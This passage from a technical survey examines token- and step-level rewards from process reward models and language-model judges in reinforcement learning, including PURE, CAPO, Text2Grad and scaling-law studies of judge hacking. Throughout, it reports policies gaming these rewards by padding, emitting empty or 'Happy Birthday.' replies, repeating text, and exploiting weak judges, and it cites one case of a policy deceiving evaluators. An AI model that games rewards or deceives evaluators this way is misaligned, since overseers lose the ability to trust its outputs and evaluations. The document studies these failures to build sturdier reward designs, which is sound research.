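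The changes in this score add up to the final score, as shaping requires. But Nikulkov used the model as PPO's value model and left training on the token-level changes to future work. This use cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%, with no measurable loss in policy quality. The model is much weaker at finding the first wrong step in a mathematics solution, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 44.9, compared with 78.3 for a much larger model trained on step labels.

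*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) computes a running estimate of the chance of success from the kind of log ratio that self-teachers use. It uses the correct answer as the feedback and adds each token's log ratio to the log-odds of success. If the chance of success is 0.5, a log ratio of −1 lowers it to 0.27. If the chance is already 0.05, the same log ratio lowers it only to 0.02. A token therefore gets little blame when the response was already likely to fail, whereas a plain self-teacher would score the two tokens alike. The method needs a reference answer, so it can't be applied directly to tasks that depend on a judge.

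The training code can use such changes in two ways. If it adds them up into returns, the first line of the algebra response gets −0.5, because its return includes the fall at the end. If it uses each change directly as an advantage, the first line gets +0.1 and only the last line gets a negative value. The second way is more precise, but it relies on every intermediate score being accurate, while the first relies mainly on the last score.

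### Judging a solution by its worst step

A mathematical solution is only as good as its weakest step, which suggests using the minimum score instead of the sum. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURE, a method based on this idea. Every step up to and including the worst one has a return equal to the worst score, and every later step has a return of 0. In the padded solution above, the first three steps each get −0.8 and the trivial steps after them get 0. PURE still penalizes sound steps before the error, as a sparse reward would.

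Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, then used it to train a 7B mathematics model. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average on five mathematics tests was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The reward model scored passages that plan a solution highest, so summing the scores encouraged planning and discouraged the calculations where errors occur, and the mathematics model learned to plan without solving anything.

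Training with the minimum was stable for more than 200 steps, and the best version averaged 49.3% accuracy. Training on known answers alone gave 48.3% and took about three times as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

At step 270, however, the policy trained only on the minimum also began to exploit the reward. It gave replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing at all, and its accuracy fell sharply while the reward rose. This happened in every run that relied on the process reward model alone.

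Adding up step scores can encourage longer solutions, because each extra step can increase the reward. Using the lowest step score as the reward can encourage shorter ones, because an extra step can lower the reward but never raise it. If each step has an independent 10% chance of a bad score, a ten-step solution has a 65% chance of containing at least one, compared with 10% for a one-step reply. Pan and colleagues list both meaningless repetition and too few steps among the common forms of reward hacking in reasoning models.

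The process reward model also reads from left to right, so its score for "Thank you." could not reflect that nothing followed. A judge that reads the finished response would detect the missing solution, but it can break the condition for dropping earlier rewards. Since judges that meet this condition can't detect where the response ends, one option is to add a verdict on the finished response to the step scores.

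Cheng and colleagues did roughly this with known answers. They kept the step scores for all 8,000 problems and added a reward for correct answers on 800 of them. When they used the minimum step score, the added reward prevented the collapse into empty replies and raised the average to 53.3%. When they summed the step scores, training again collapsed at step 25 despite the added reward.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Most of it came from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four tests, the mixture averaged 46.0%, compared with 45.4% for the step scores alone. With a general 7B model instead of the mathematics model, those averages were 44.5% and 42.0%, which is better evidence of a real gain.

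Policies also exploited step scores in two other ways. In one variant, the baseline penalised responses with more steps, so the policy wrote its whole solution as a single step. In another, with the step scores doubled, the policy produced long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates after these responses first appeared. Giving them no reward helped little, because the policy learned kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

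### Penalising the steps a judge calls wrong

The scores in these experiments came from trained process reward models. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, used a prompted judge instead, with 70 or 72 billion parameters. It reads a response with numbered steps, compares it with a reference solution and lists the wrong steps. A program also checks the final answer. The reward for each token is

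$$R_t = W_{\text{whole}}\times[\text{answer correct}]-W_{\text{step}}\times[\text{token in a wrong step}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. CAPO doesn't sum these rewards. It gets the advantages by pooling and normalising them across all responses to a prompt, as *Grad2Reward* does with returns.

Xie and colleagues recommend a whole-answer weight of 2 and a step weight of 1, so that every token in a correct response gets a higher reward than any token in a wrong response. The table shows how a larger step weight changes the advantages for two example responses, one correct and one wrong. Each response has four equally long steps, and the judge flags one step in each.

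| Tokens | Step weight 1 | Step weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, sound step | +1.15 | +0.94 |
| Correct answer, flagged step | +0.23 | −1.15 |
| Wrong answer, sound step | −0.69 | +0.10 |
| Wrong answer, flagged step | −1.61 | −1.99 |

With a step weight of 5, the sound steps of the wrong response get a positive advantage, because their reward is 0 and the heavy penalties have pulled the mean below zero. Their advantage stays positive however many sound steps are added, since rewards of 0 can't bring the mean up to zero. Training therefore encourages long, safe passages that don't lead to the answer, even though the algorithm never adds up the rewards.

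As this example suggests, when Xie and colleagues trained a 1.5B model with a step weight of 5, responses grew longer and the average reward per token rose, but accuracy fell. The next table shows the percentage of problems solved at each step weight, with the whole-answer weight fixed at 2.

| Test set | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 47.8 | 47.6 | 51.1 | 46.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 17.6 | 19.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 |
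| AMC23 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 19.9 | 16.6 |

A step weight of 5 gave the worst results on all three tests. The evidence for making the whole-answer weight strictly larger than the step weight is weaker. Equal weights gave the best result on MATH-500, and their average over the three tests was only 0.7 points lower than the average with a step weight of 1.

Longer responses aren't always a sign of gaming, so a developer has to look at length and accuracy together. With the recommended weights, CAPO's responses were also longer than GRPO's, and accuracy rose too.

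The judge makes mistakes, so Xie and colleagues asked it for four critiques of each response. Penalising only the steps that all four critiques flagged worked best for the smallest models, while penalising steps that at least half of them flagged worked better for the 3B and 7B models. Removing the reference solution from the judge's prompt made little difference to the 7B model, which averaged 37.9% across mathematics and general reasoning without it and 38.0% with it. This is encouraging for tasks without reference solutions, although a program still checked the final answers.

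### Paying for steps only when the answer is right

A stricter option is to ignore the step scores of any response that fails. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes one such method, Posterior-GRPO, which trains models to write code and counts the reward for reasoning only if the program runs successfully. Under this rule, the padded wrong solution with a sum of 3.7 would receive no reward.

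The rule still rewards padding if the training code adds up the step scores. A correct solution with three steps at 0.9 earns 2.7, and adding three trivial steps with the same score raises that to 5.4. Using the minimum or the average would avoid this. The rule also gives no credit for a nearly correct attempt, which is when step scores would be most informative. It also needs a trustworthy check of the outcome. If a judge decides which responses succeed, the policy may learn to game that verdict instead.

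In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) measured how often summed step rewards favour the wrong response. They used about 84,000 existing responses to 5,750 exam questions, with each line of reasoning labelled +1 (good) or −1 (bad). For each response, they added the labels to the reward for a correct answer, then checked which response to each question had the highest total. For example, a wrong response with ten good lines gets 10, while a correct one with five good lines gets 6, including 1 for the correct answer.

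Of the responses, 10.6% had the highest total for their question, and nearly a third of those were wrong. Among the correct responses, 86% had a lower total than the highest-scoring response to the same question. Long, plausible reasoning that ends in the wrong answer can therefore receive the highest reward. The study reports no training run, so it shows that the incentive exists but not that a policy learns to follow it. Gao and colleagues' Delta did worse on one measure, raising the share of all responses that were wrong but tied for the highest total from 3.2% to 13.5%.

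Forbes and colleagues propose subtracting a response's average step reward from the reward for each step. The step rewards then add up to zero, so only the correctness of the answer affects the total. They prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged, and in their data no wrong response ranked first.

The proof concerns the total for the whole response, so it may not apply to a training algorithm that drops earlier rewards. In the three-step wrong solution, subtracting the average gives 0.57, 0.57 and −1.13. With the three trivial steps added, the average rises to 0.62, each good step gets 0.28, and the bad step gets −1.42. The total is zero in both cases, but after the third step, the return is 0 for stopping and 0.85 for padding. The subtracted average depends on later steps, so it breaks the same condition as the detective story. Giving every token the total would remove the incentive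 to pad, but it would also remove any influence of the step scores.

Another way to avoid rewarding length is to compare each step with the step at the same position in other responses. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this with scores from the policy's own probabilities. If only one response in a group reaches a given position, it is compared with itself and gets a step advantage of 0, so a policy can't gain by writing beyond the point where the others stopped. The method doesn't use a judge, but the same comparison would work with a judge's scores.

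### Dense and sparse rewards from the same judge

Judged steps are worth the extra work only if they do better than one overall score from the same judge. This comparison is fairly well controlled for methods that divide a verdict among the tokens, because *CoCA* and the equal-credit version it beat used the same rubric verdicts.

There is less clean evidence on judges that mark individual steps, because asking a judge for a list of errors instead of a score also gives the training code more information. Xie and colleagues come closest to a fair test. They trained some policies with CAPO and others with GRPO, using a generative judge's verdict on the whole response, again combined with a program that checks the answer. The table gives the average percentage of mathematics problems the policies solved.

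| Policy | One verdict per response | CAPO, one critique | CAPO, best of two voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 13.7 | 13.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.9 | 29.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3 3B | 21.2 | 20.6 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.1 | 34.4 | 34.8 |

With a single critique, the step penalties clearly helped only the 7B model, and they did slightly worse than the overall verdict with the 3B model. With voting, they beat the overall verdict with every model, but choosing the better of two voting rules after seeing the results overstates CAPO's advantage. The 7B model solved 31.3% before reinforcement learning, so training on the overall verdict had not improved it, and a better-tuned baseline might have closed some of the gap. The step-penalty and overall-verdict versions also use different formulas to combine the judge's output with the answer check.

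*Text2Grad*, by contrast, reports that PPO with a process reward model did worse than PPO with one score per response, on summaries (a ROUGE-L of 0.254 against 0.262) and on code (60.3% against 62.5%). Labelling about 70% of the tokens in each summary, instead of the roughly 30% in *Text2Grad*'s chosen spans, lowered ROUGE-L from 0.291 to 0.196, no better than before reinforcement learning. Many of the extra labels fell on function words, so they added noise to the returns of every token before them.

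Neither study used the same set of judgements once as separate step penalties and once as a single total. Huang and colleagues did this for citations, but without a judge's critiques.

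## Do judge-derived rewards fall on the right words?

Judge-derived rewards usually fall near the right words, but often not exactly on them. Before relying on these rewards, a developer needs to check whether the judge's verdict is right, whether its marks are in the right place, and whether training on those marks improves the policy, because passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the next.

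For example, a judge could correctly reject the algebra response that ends in x = −14 but mark the valid line before it, 5x = 6x − 14, as the error. Even if the judge marked the last line instead, the policy might replace −14 with another wrong number.

### Is the verdict right?

A judge can match people's scores well on the examples used to tune its prompt and much less well on new ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) tuned a judge's prompt for rating code from 1 to 5. The judge gave exactly the same score as people on 12 of the 15 code directories used for tuning (80%), but matched the reference scores on only 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%). If it still matched the original 12, it matched only 16 of the 39 new directories (41%).

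However, people scored only the first 15 directories. A model scored the other 39, and it had been tuned to come within 0.3 points of the human scores on average, so some of the disagreement may come from its errors.

Four rounds of rewriting the scoring criteria brought no improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, or five more directories. The sample is small, but the result supports the concern about *Grad2Reward*, whose judge gives its verdict without reasoning first.

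A correct verdict can also rest on faulty analysis. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that judging final answers and finding faulty steps are different abilities, and recommends reporting both. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a proof-checking model with a reward for sound analysis as well as for the right verdict. The finished system accepts a proof only if it passes all eight independent checks, because a single check can easily miss a subtle flaw.

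Being this strict also means rejecting more sound proofs. If each of eight independent checks catches a flaw 30% of the time and wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time, together they catch the flaw 94% of the time but reject 34% of sound proofs.

### How closely do *Text2Grad*'s marks match GPT-4o's?

*Text2Grad* trains an 8B judge to imitate GPT-4o's marks and compares the two models' marks token by token. Precision is the share of the judge's marks that GPT-4o also made, and recall is the share of GPT-4o's marks that the judge reproduced. The last column shows how often people approved of the marks.

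| Task | Good tokens, precision | Good tokens, recall | Bad tokens, precision | Bad tokens, recall | Approved by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 86% |
| Question answering | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 82% |
| Code | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 94% |

In question answering, for every 100 tokens that GPT-4o marks as bad, the judge marks 22 of the same tokens and about 26 that GPT-4o does not. In code, it marks 71 of the same tokens and about 14 that GPT-4o does not. Faults in code are probably easier to locate because they are more definite, and GPT-4o had the test results when it labeled the code.

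Many of the mismatches concern where a span begins and ends. On one set of questions, GPT-4o marked 812 bad spans and the judge marked 528. Of these, 167 matched exactly and 274 overlapped in part. If each exact or partial match pairs one of the judge's spans with one of GPT-4o's, 84% of the judge's bad spans matched or overlapped one of GPT-4o's, but the judge missed 46% of the spans GPT-4o marked.

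People's approval is much higher than these figures because the annotators had an easier task. Three of them read the judge's critique of 100 responses per task and checked whether its marks were correct. Faults that the judge missed didn't count against it. A judge that correctly marked one of five equally long bad phrases would get full approval, although its recall would be 20%.

People could also approve of a phrase that GPT-4o had not marked, since GPT-4o could list at most two bad phrases per summary. *Text2Grad* cites the approval figures both for the 8B judge and for the annotation process based on GPT-4o, so it isn't entirely clear whose marks people checked. The precision and recall figures are limited too, because they measure how well a model imitates GPT-4o, whose marks are not gold labels.

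### Locating errors in facts and translations

Benchmarks with human annotations give a more independent test. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six existing datasets into 6,461 responses in which people had marked false or unsupported passages. Its main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

GPT-5-mini, prompted to find the errors, scored 0.498 on exact spans and 0.691 on whole sentences. A 13B model trained for the task had the highest span score, 0.518, but it was trained on data from the same source as about 41% of the benchmark. It scored 0.835 on summaries from that source and only 0.323 and 0.357 on two other sets of summaries. For a new task, a prompted model seems the safer choice. The tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

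GPT-5-mini's marks at least partly overlapped 74.9% of the human spans, so much of its low span score comes from disagreement about boundaries. Its overlong spans were 23 words too long on average. *Mycelium* (2026) likewise found that scores change with where annotators draw boundaries.

Of the spans that GPT-5-mini missed completely, GPT-5.4 judged 64% to be human labelling errors. If that is right, GPT-5-mini missed only about 11% of the real errors. But no human verified these judgements, and the spans that GPT-5-mini found weren't checked in the same way.

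Reasoning before marking helped all three models tested. Qwen3-4B gained the most, and its span score rose from 0.298 to 0.442. Without reasoning, it often marked errors in responses that had none.

In translation, even people often mark different words. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) compares evaluators with human reference marks and gives these results in percent:

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
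|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 44.3 | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| MQM-AE | 53.8 | 22.2 | 31.4 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 42.1 | 19.9 | 27.0 |

The two automatic systems, both based on language models, do worse than the human evaluator mainly because they miss more errors. Their marks are about as precise as the human's.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also found low agreement, with an F1 of at most 0.36 between any two annotators on any type of error. People mostly agreed with each other more than with the models. But for major errors and mistranslations, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. Because people disagree so much, a low score against one person's marks doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is wrong.

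Even a correct quote may not identify the right place, because the quoted string can occur more than once in the text. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), this was true of 21% of the marked errors in one set of English–German translations. Asking the judge to also quote some of the surrounding text helps to identify the right occurrence.

### Locating the faulty step

In ProcessBench, a widely used mathematics test, a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains that the test's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on wrong solutions and accuracy on correct ones. A judge that is right on 60% of wrong solutions and 90% of correct ones scores 72%, while one that accepts every solution scores zero.

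*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that models are generally worse at locating an error than at recognising a correct solution. Its process reward model, trained without step labels, beat a prompted judge by 8 F1 points on grade-school problems and 14 on olympiad problems. Prompting a language model is therefore not always the best way to get step scores, even when no human labels are available.

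Results in medical reasoning are similar. A process reward model built for *MedPRMBench* (2026) found 69.1% of the faulty steps in chains where errors had been inserted into reasoning written by a language model, and 81.3% in the other class of chains. The lower figure may be more relevant to training, because a policy's responses are also written by a language model.

Benchmarks also differ in which steps they count as wrong. ProcessBench labels only the first error, while *Hard2Verify* (2025) also counts every step that builds on an earlier mistake. If the error had been in the second line of the algebra response, *Hard2Verify* would count the lines after it as wrong too, even if each followed correctly from the one before. A judge can be accurate by this standard and still discourage valid deductions when its labels are used as rewards.

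### Does attribution find what caused the verdict?

*Grad2Reward* uses gradients to estimate how much each token influenced the judge's verdict. One could test these estimates directly by deleting the tokens with the largest shares of the reward and running the judge again. If the estimates were right, the verdict's probability should fall more than it does after deleting random tokens. *Grad2Reward* reports training results instead of this test. Those results show that the rewards can be useful, but not that the highest-scoring tokens caused the verdict.

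Judge-derived rewards may miss important words when a response repeats itself. Suppose a response tells a patient in two separate places to seek emergency care. The judge is 99% sure that the response meets the criterion with both instructions, 98% sure with only one, and 5% sure with neither. Removing both instructions would therefore change the verdict, but removing one has almost no effect. The gradient measures the effect of small changes to the response as it stands, so it may give both instructions low scores. The softmax would then give unrelated words nearly as large a share of the reward as the instructions.

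Even an accurate attribution method would identify only which words raised the judge's score. If confident wording raised the score, those words would get the reward whether or not they made the response better.

### What does a wrong mark do to the update?

Suppose the training code uses each mark directly as the token's advantage. If m_t is the judge's mark and m*_t is the correct one, the update is

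$$\sum_t m_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=\sum_t m^*_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\sum_t(m_t-m^*_t)\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The first sum on the right is the update that correct marks would give. The second is the effect of the judge's mistakes.

| Mistake | Correct mark | Judge's mark | Difference | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed error | −1 | 0 | +1 | No correction |
| Neutral token marked bad | 0 | −1 | −1 | Needless penalty |
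| Good token marked bad | +1 | −1 | −2 | Push in the wrong direction |

If the judge catches only 22% of bad tokens, their average mark is −0.22 instead of −1. Training still discourages them, but it needs about 4.5 times as many samples to have the same total effect. If the judge marks 20% of good tokens as bad and the rest as good, their average mark falls from 1 to 0.6. If it marked more than half of them as bad, training would discourage good tokens.

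False marks on neutral tokens can cancel out. If the judge is equally likely to penalise every token that the policy might have written at a position, the penalties add noise to training but their average effect is zero, because the probabilities of those tokens always add up to 1. But if the judge penalises a particular word, such as "perhaps", more often than the alternatives, the penalties accumulate and the policy learns to avoid that word.

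Normalising the marks can reward a missed error. Suppose a response has ten tokens, two of them wrong, and the judge marks only one. The marks have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so normalising within the response gives the marked token −3 and the missed one +0.33. The update then makes the missed error slightly more likely. With correct marks, both wrong tokens would get −2.

*Text2Grad* argues that precision matters more than recall, because wrong marks corrupt the update, while missed ones only make it sparser. The BALTO experiments support this, since penalising a fifth of the true tokens did far more damage than missing a fifth of the false ones.

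*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study of rewards for whole responses, suggests the opposite. The researchers trained models to explain the decisions of access-control rules. A program could calculate exactly which facts each decision depended on, so they could compare faulty rewards with the true quality of every explanation. For the same amount of error in ranking explanations, rewards that were too generous did 2.3 times as much damage as rewards that were too strict. Generous rewards also did more damage in a second implementation, but its estimate of the ratio ranged from 1.0 to 10.5.

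The two results may differ because BALTO's missed errors were random, whereas the generous rewards in the other study were wrong in a consistent way. One of those rewards did not penalize irrelevant reasons, so the policy learned to list many of them, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite a study of grade-school mathematics in which random rejections of right answers did more damage than random acceptances of wrong ones. Random oversights mostly weaken the signal, but if a judge always overlooks the same fault, the policy can learn to exploit it. Extending this to individual tokens is an inference.

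Marking more tokens doesn't necessarily help. When *Text2Grad* labelled about 70% of the tokens in each summary, it lost its gain in ROUGE-L, and the policy's single-word overlap with the reference summaries fell from 0.285 before reinforcement learning to 0.222. This fits the idea that marks on unimportant words do harm, although the comparison doesn't show how many of the extra marks were wrong.

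### When a correct mark isn't enough

A penalty discourages a bad step without supplying a better one. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters on hard problems, using 334 mathematics problems that a 4B model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The model compared one of its wrong solutions with a reference solution, identified the first wrong step and wrote a replacement. It then made 32 attempts to finish each problem from several starting points.

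| Starting point | Problems solved at least once, out of 334 |
|---|---|
| After the wrong step | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 31 |
| After a replacement written with the reference solution | 80 |
| After a replacement written without it | 47 |

(The paper also reports average success rates, but several are too low to be consistent with these counts.)

Removing the wrong step barely helped, presumably because the model usually went wrong again. Supplying a better step helped much more. So even a correctly placed penalty may achieve little if the policy rarely produces a better step. The experiment didn't test training with penalties, though, and on easier problems a policy would find a good alternative more often.

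*Text2Grad* has another example of accurate labels that didn't help. Its baseline process reward model matched GPT-4o's step labels with an F1 of 78% on summaries and 81% on code. But PPO with this model did worse on both tasks than PPO with one score per response.

### Testing a judge-trained policy with another judge

When another judge grades the trained policy, a higher score may mean that the policy improved, or that it learned something both judges wrongly score highly. In a case Wahi observed, an automatic optimiser rewrote an agent's prompt to make its explanations use the judge's preferred terms. The judge's approval rate for the explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

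*Grad2Reward*'s main evaluation has this circularity. During training, a frozen copy of the policy evaluates responses against rubrics, and larger language models later grade the final policy's responses against rubrics from the same datasets. The test questions are new and the graders use different prompts, so the results don't simply reflect memorised answers. But the graders may favour the same phrases as the training judge, and they may miss faults that the rubrics don't mention.

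A second grader from another model family removes part of the problem. With the Qwen2.5 1.5B policy, *Grad2Reward* beat GRPO on HealthBench by 5.0 points when a Qwen model graded the answers and by 4.0 when a Mistral model did, so any preference that Qwen models share explains little of the gain. However, the two graders gave the same policy scores of 44.5 and 36.4, a difference larger than the gain, so their agreement about which method is better doesn't mean that either measures quality accurately.

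Testing with new rubrics is also more informative. A policy trained on medical questions with criteria drafted by language models scored 42.1 on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, compared with 37.6 for GRPO. This makes it less likely that the policy only learned to satisfy one style of rubric, but a language model still judged whether each answer met the criteria. GPQA-Diamond, the only test with an answer key after open-ended training, is inconclusive because all the methods scored close to chance.

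## Does a better judge stop the policy from gaming it?

When a policy trains against an imperfect reward, the reward keeps rising, while the quality it stands for rises at first and then falls. Developers had often noticed this but seldom tracked it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, measured it using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the large model's preferences. They then trained policies against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

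With larger reward models, true quality rose higher before it fell. In most later experiments with language-model judges, a better judge helped, but in one it led to a policy that also deceived the evaluators. All of these experiments gave one reward for the whole response, so applying their results to token-level rewards is an inference.

### Where the curve turns

Gao and colleagues found that true quality in reinforcement learning follows a simple curve:

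$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, so it grows as training moves the two apart. The α term is the early gain, and the β term is the growing loss from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The slope is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1).

α barely depended on the size of the reward model, but β shrank as the reward model grew. To take some made-up values, suppose α is 1. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 then moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5, and raises the quality there from 1.4 to 1.8. The curve still turns down. At a distance of about 12, even the policy with the better reward model is back to the quality it started with.

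A larger policy didn't exploit the reward model more. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, and the gap between its reward and its true quality was almost the same. Penalising the policy for this distance had much the same effect as stopping training early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that quality also rises and then falls when a policy trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a reward model.

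### Eight judges on school mathematics

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested ordinary language models as judges, without training them for the job. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion. Each judge read a grade-school mathematics problem and a proposed solution, without the reference answer. It was then asked whether the final answer was correct, without reasoning first, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No".

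Wang trained 12 pairings of policy and judge with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps and tested them on 200 new problems. Before training, the smaller policy solved 33% and the larger one 61%. The table shows the results with a weak and a strong judge from the same family. A response counts as accepted if it scores above a threshold that 80% of correct solutions passed before training.

| Policy | Judge | Correct, % (start → step 150) | Accepted, % (start → step 150) |
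|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33 → 9 | 68 → 100 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61 → 43 | 78 → 99 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 61 → 61 | 66 → 78 |

The weak judge ended up accepting nearly everything while accuracy collapsed. The strong judge prevented the collapse, but training with it didn't measurably improve the policies either. No judge-trained pairing gained more than 0.04 in accuracy, averaged over its runs, at any point in training.

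Wang repeated the recipe with known answers in place of the judge, because a short training run on a small model might not raise accuracy with any reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054. The smaller policy's rose by 0.022, which is within the margin of error. This is evidence that the judge limited the larger policy's gain, but the smaller policy may have had little to gain in 150 steps. Even for the larger policy, the evidence is not overwhelming, because the 95% interval for its gain with known answers runs from 0.013 to 0.096, and single runs with a judge gained as much as 0.085.

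These accuracies come from responses in which the policy always chose its most probable token. By contrast, accuracy on the responses it sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. With the 3B judge, the larger policy's accuracy on sampled responses rose by 23 points in 50 steps, but its accuracy with the most probable tokens rose by only 3.5, again within the margin of error. The policy was mostly becoming more consistent in giving the answers it already favoured. That consistency is useful to anyone who samples a single response, but a developer who tracked only sampled accuracy would have thought the policy was learning new mathematics.

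The accepted mistakes look like ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge gave this solution 0.82 out of 1.

A judge that scored each step might have caught that sum, since it would have had only three numbers to add. But in a sample of 220 accepted responses that the answer check had counted as wrong, the first error was an arithmetic slip in only 54 and a wrong plan in 127. A plan can be wrong because it leaves out a step, even when every step it includes is correct, and then the judge has no words to mark. Scoring steps separately would also bring back the incentive to pad responses if the training code added up the scores.

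### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy?

Researchers disagree about what makes a judge easy to game. Some think it depends on the gap in ability between the judge and the policy, so a judge becomes vulnerable as the policy catches up with it and overtakes it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models the chance of successful oversight in this way. Others think it depends on how well the judge can tell right from wrong, regardless of which policy it is judging.

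*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence for the first view. The researchers trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The policy started slightly below the judge's own accuracy of about 67% and soon overtook it. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on known answers, and then declined while the reward kept rising. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

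When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the policy started gaming it sooner. But this change both made the judge less skilled and widened the policy's advantage over it, so either could explain the result.

Separating them requires a weaker judge with a larger lead over its policy. Wang set up two such comparisons. The measure of skill is the AUC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen wrong one. The judge's lead is the log-odds of its AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. For example, a judge with an AUC of 0.844 (log-odds 1.69) has a lead of 2.40 over a policy with an accuracy of 0.33 (log-odds −0.71).

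Wang then tracked how far each judge's false-positive rate had moved from its starting value toward 100%. For example, a judge that accepts 20% of wrong responses at the start and 60% later scores 0.5, because its rate has risen by half of the possible 80 percentage points.

| Pairing | AUC | Lead | Steps to reach 0.5 | Level in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B judge, 0.5B policy | 0.844 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
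| 7B judge, 1.5B policy | 0.873 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 1.5B judge, 0.5B policy | 0.740 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 3B judge, 1.5B policy | 0.808 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

If the judge's lead over the policy determined how quickly gaming set in, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long to game the 3B judge as the larger policy took to game the 7B judge. Instead, it gamed the 3B judge 3.5 times sooner. The second comparison, in the lower two rows, showed the same pattern. The factor of 3.5 probably overstates the difference, because the threshold of 0.5 is just above the level where the 7B judge's runs settled, and some of them barely reached it. With a threshold of 0.3, the factor is 2.6.

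The 12 pairings still can't settle the dispute. They include only two policies, and for each policy the lead is the judge's skill minus a constant. Both views therefore rank the judges for a given policy in the same order, so only comparisons between the two policies can distinguish the views. Across all 12 pairings, the final level of gaming had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the AUC and −0.30 with the lead. But the 95% interval for the difference between these correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The true uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats the pairings as independent even though they share judges and policies.

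The experiment also barely tests the case that worries people most, a policy much more capable than its judge. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved 58.5% of the problems, about as many as the policy did. A better test would include several more policies, some of them much more capable than their judges. For now, the evidence leans toward the judge's own skill being what matters. Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size made little difference supports this, though they tested only two policies, both small by today's standards.

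A judge's skill depends on more than its size. In each of the three model families that Wang tested at more than one size, the larger judge resisted gaming better. But among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all paired with the smaller policy, the final level of gaming was 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

### Judges that have something to check against

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses can also poorly predict how well it holds up in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied checkers, which are models that compare a final answer with a reference answer when a simple program fails to match them. Fine-tuning one checker raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%, but the best policy trained with it averaged 55.6% on six mathematics tests, compared with 57.3% with the original checker.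 Some of the fine-tuned checkers were both more accurate and easier to exploit. The fixed test contained responses from models that had never trained against the checker, so it could not include the odd patterns that a policy discovers during training.

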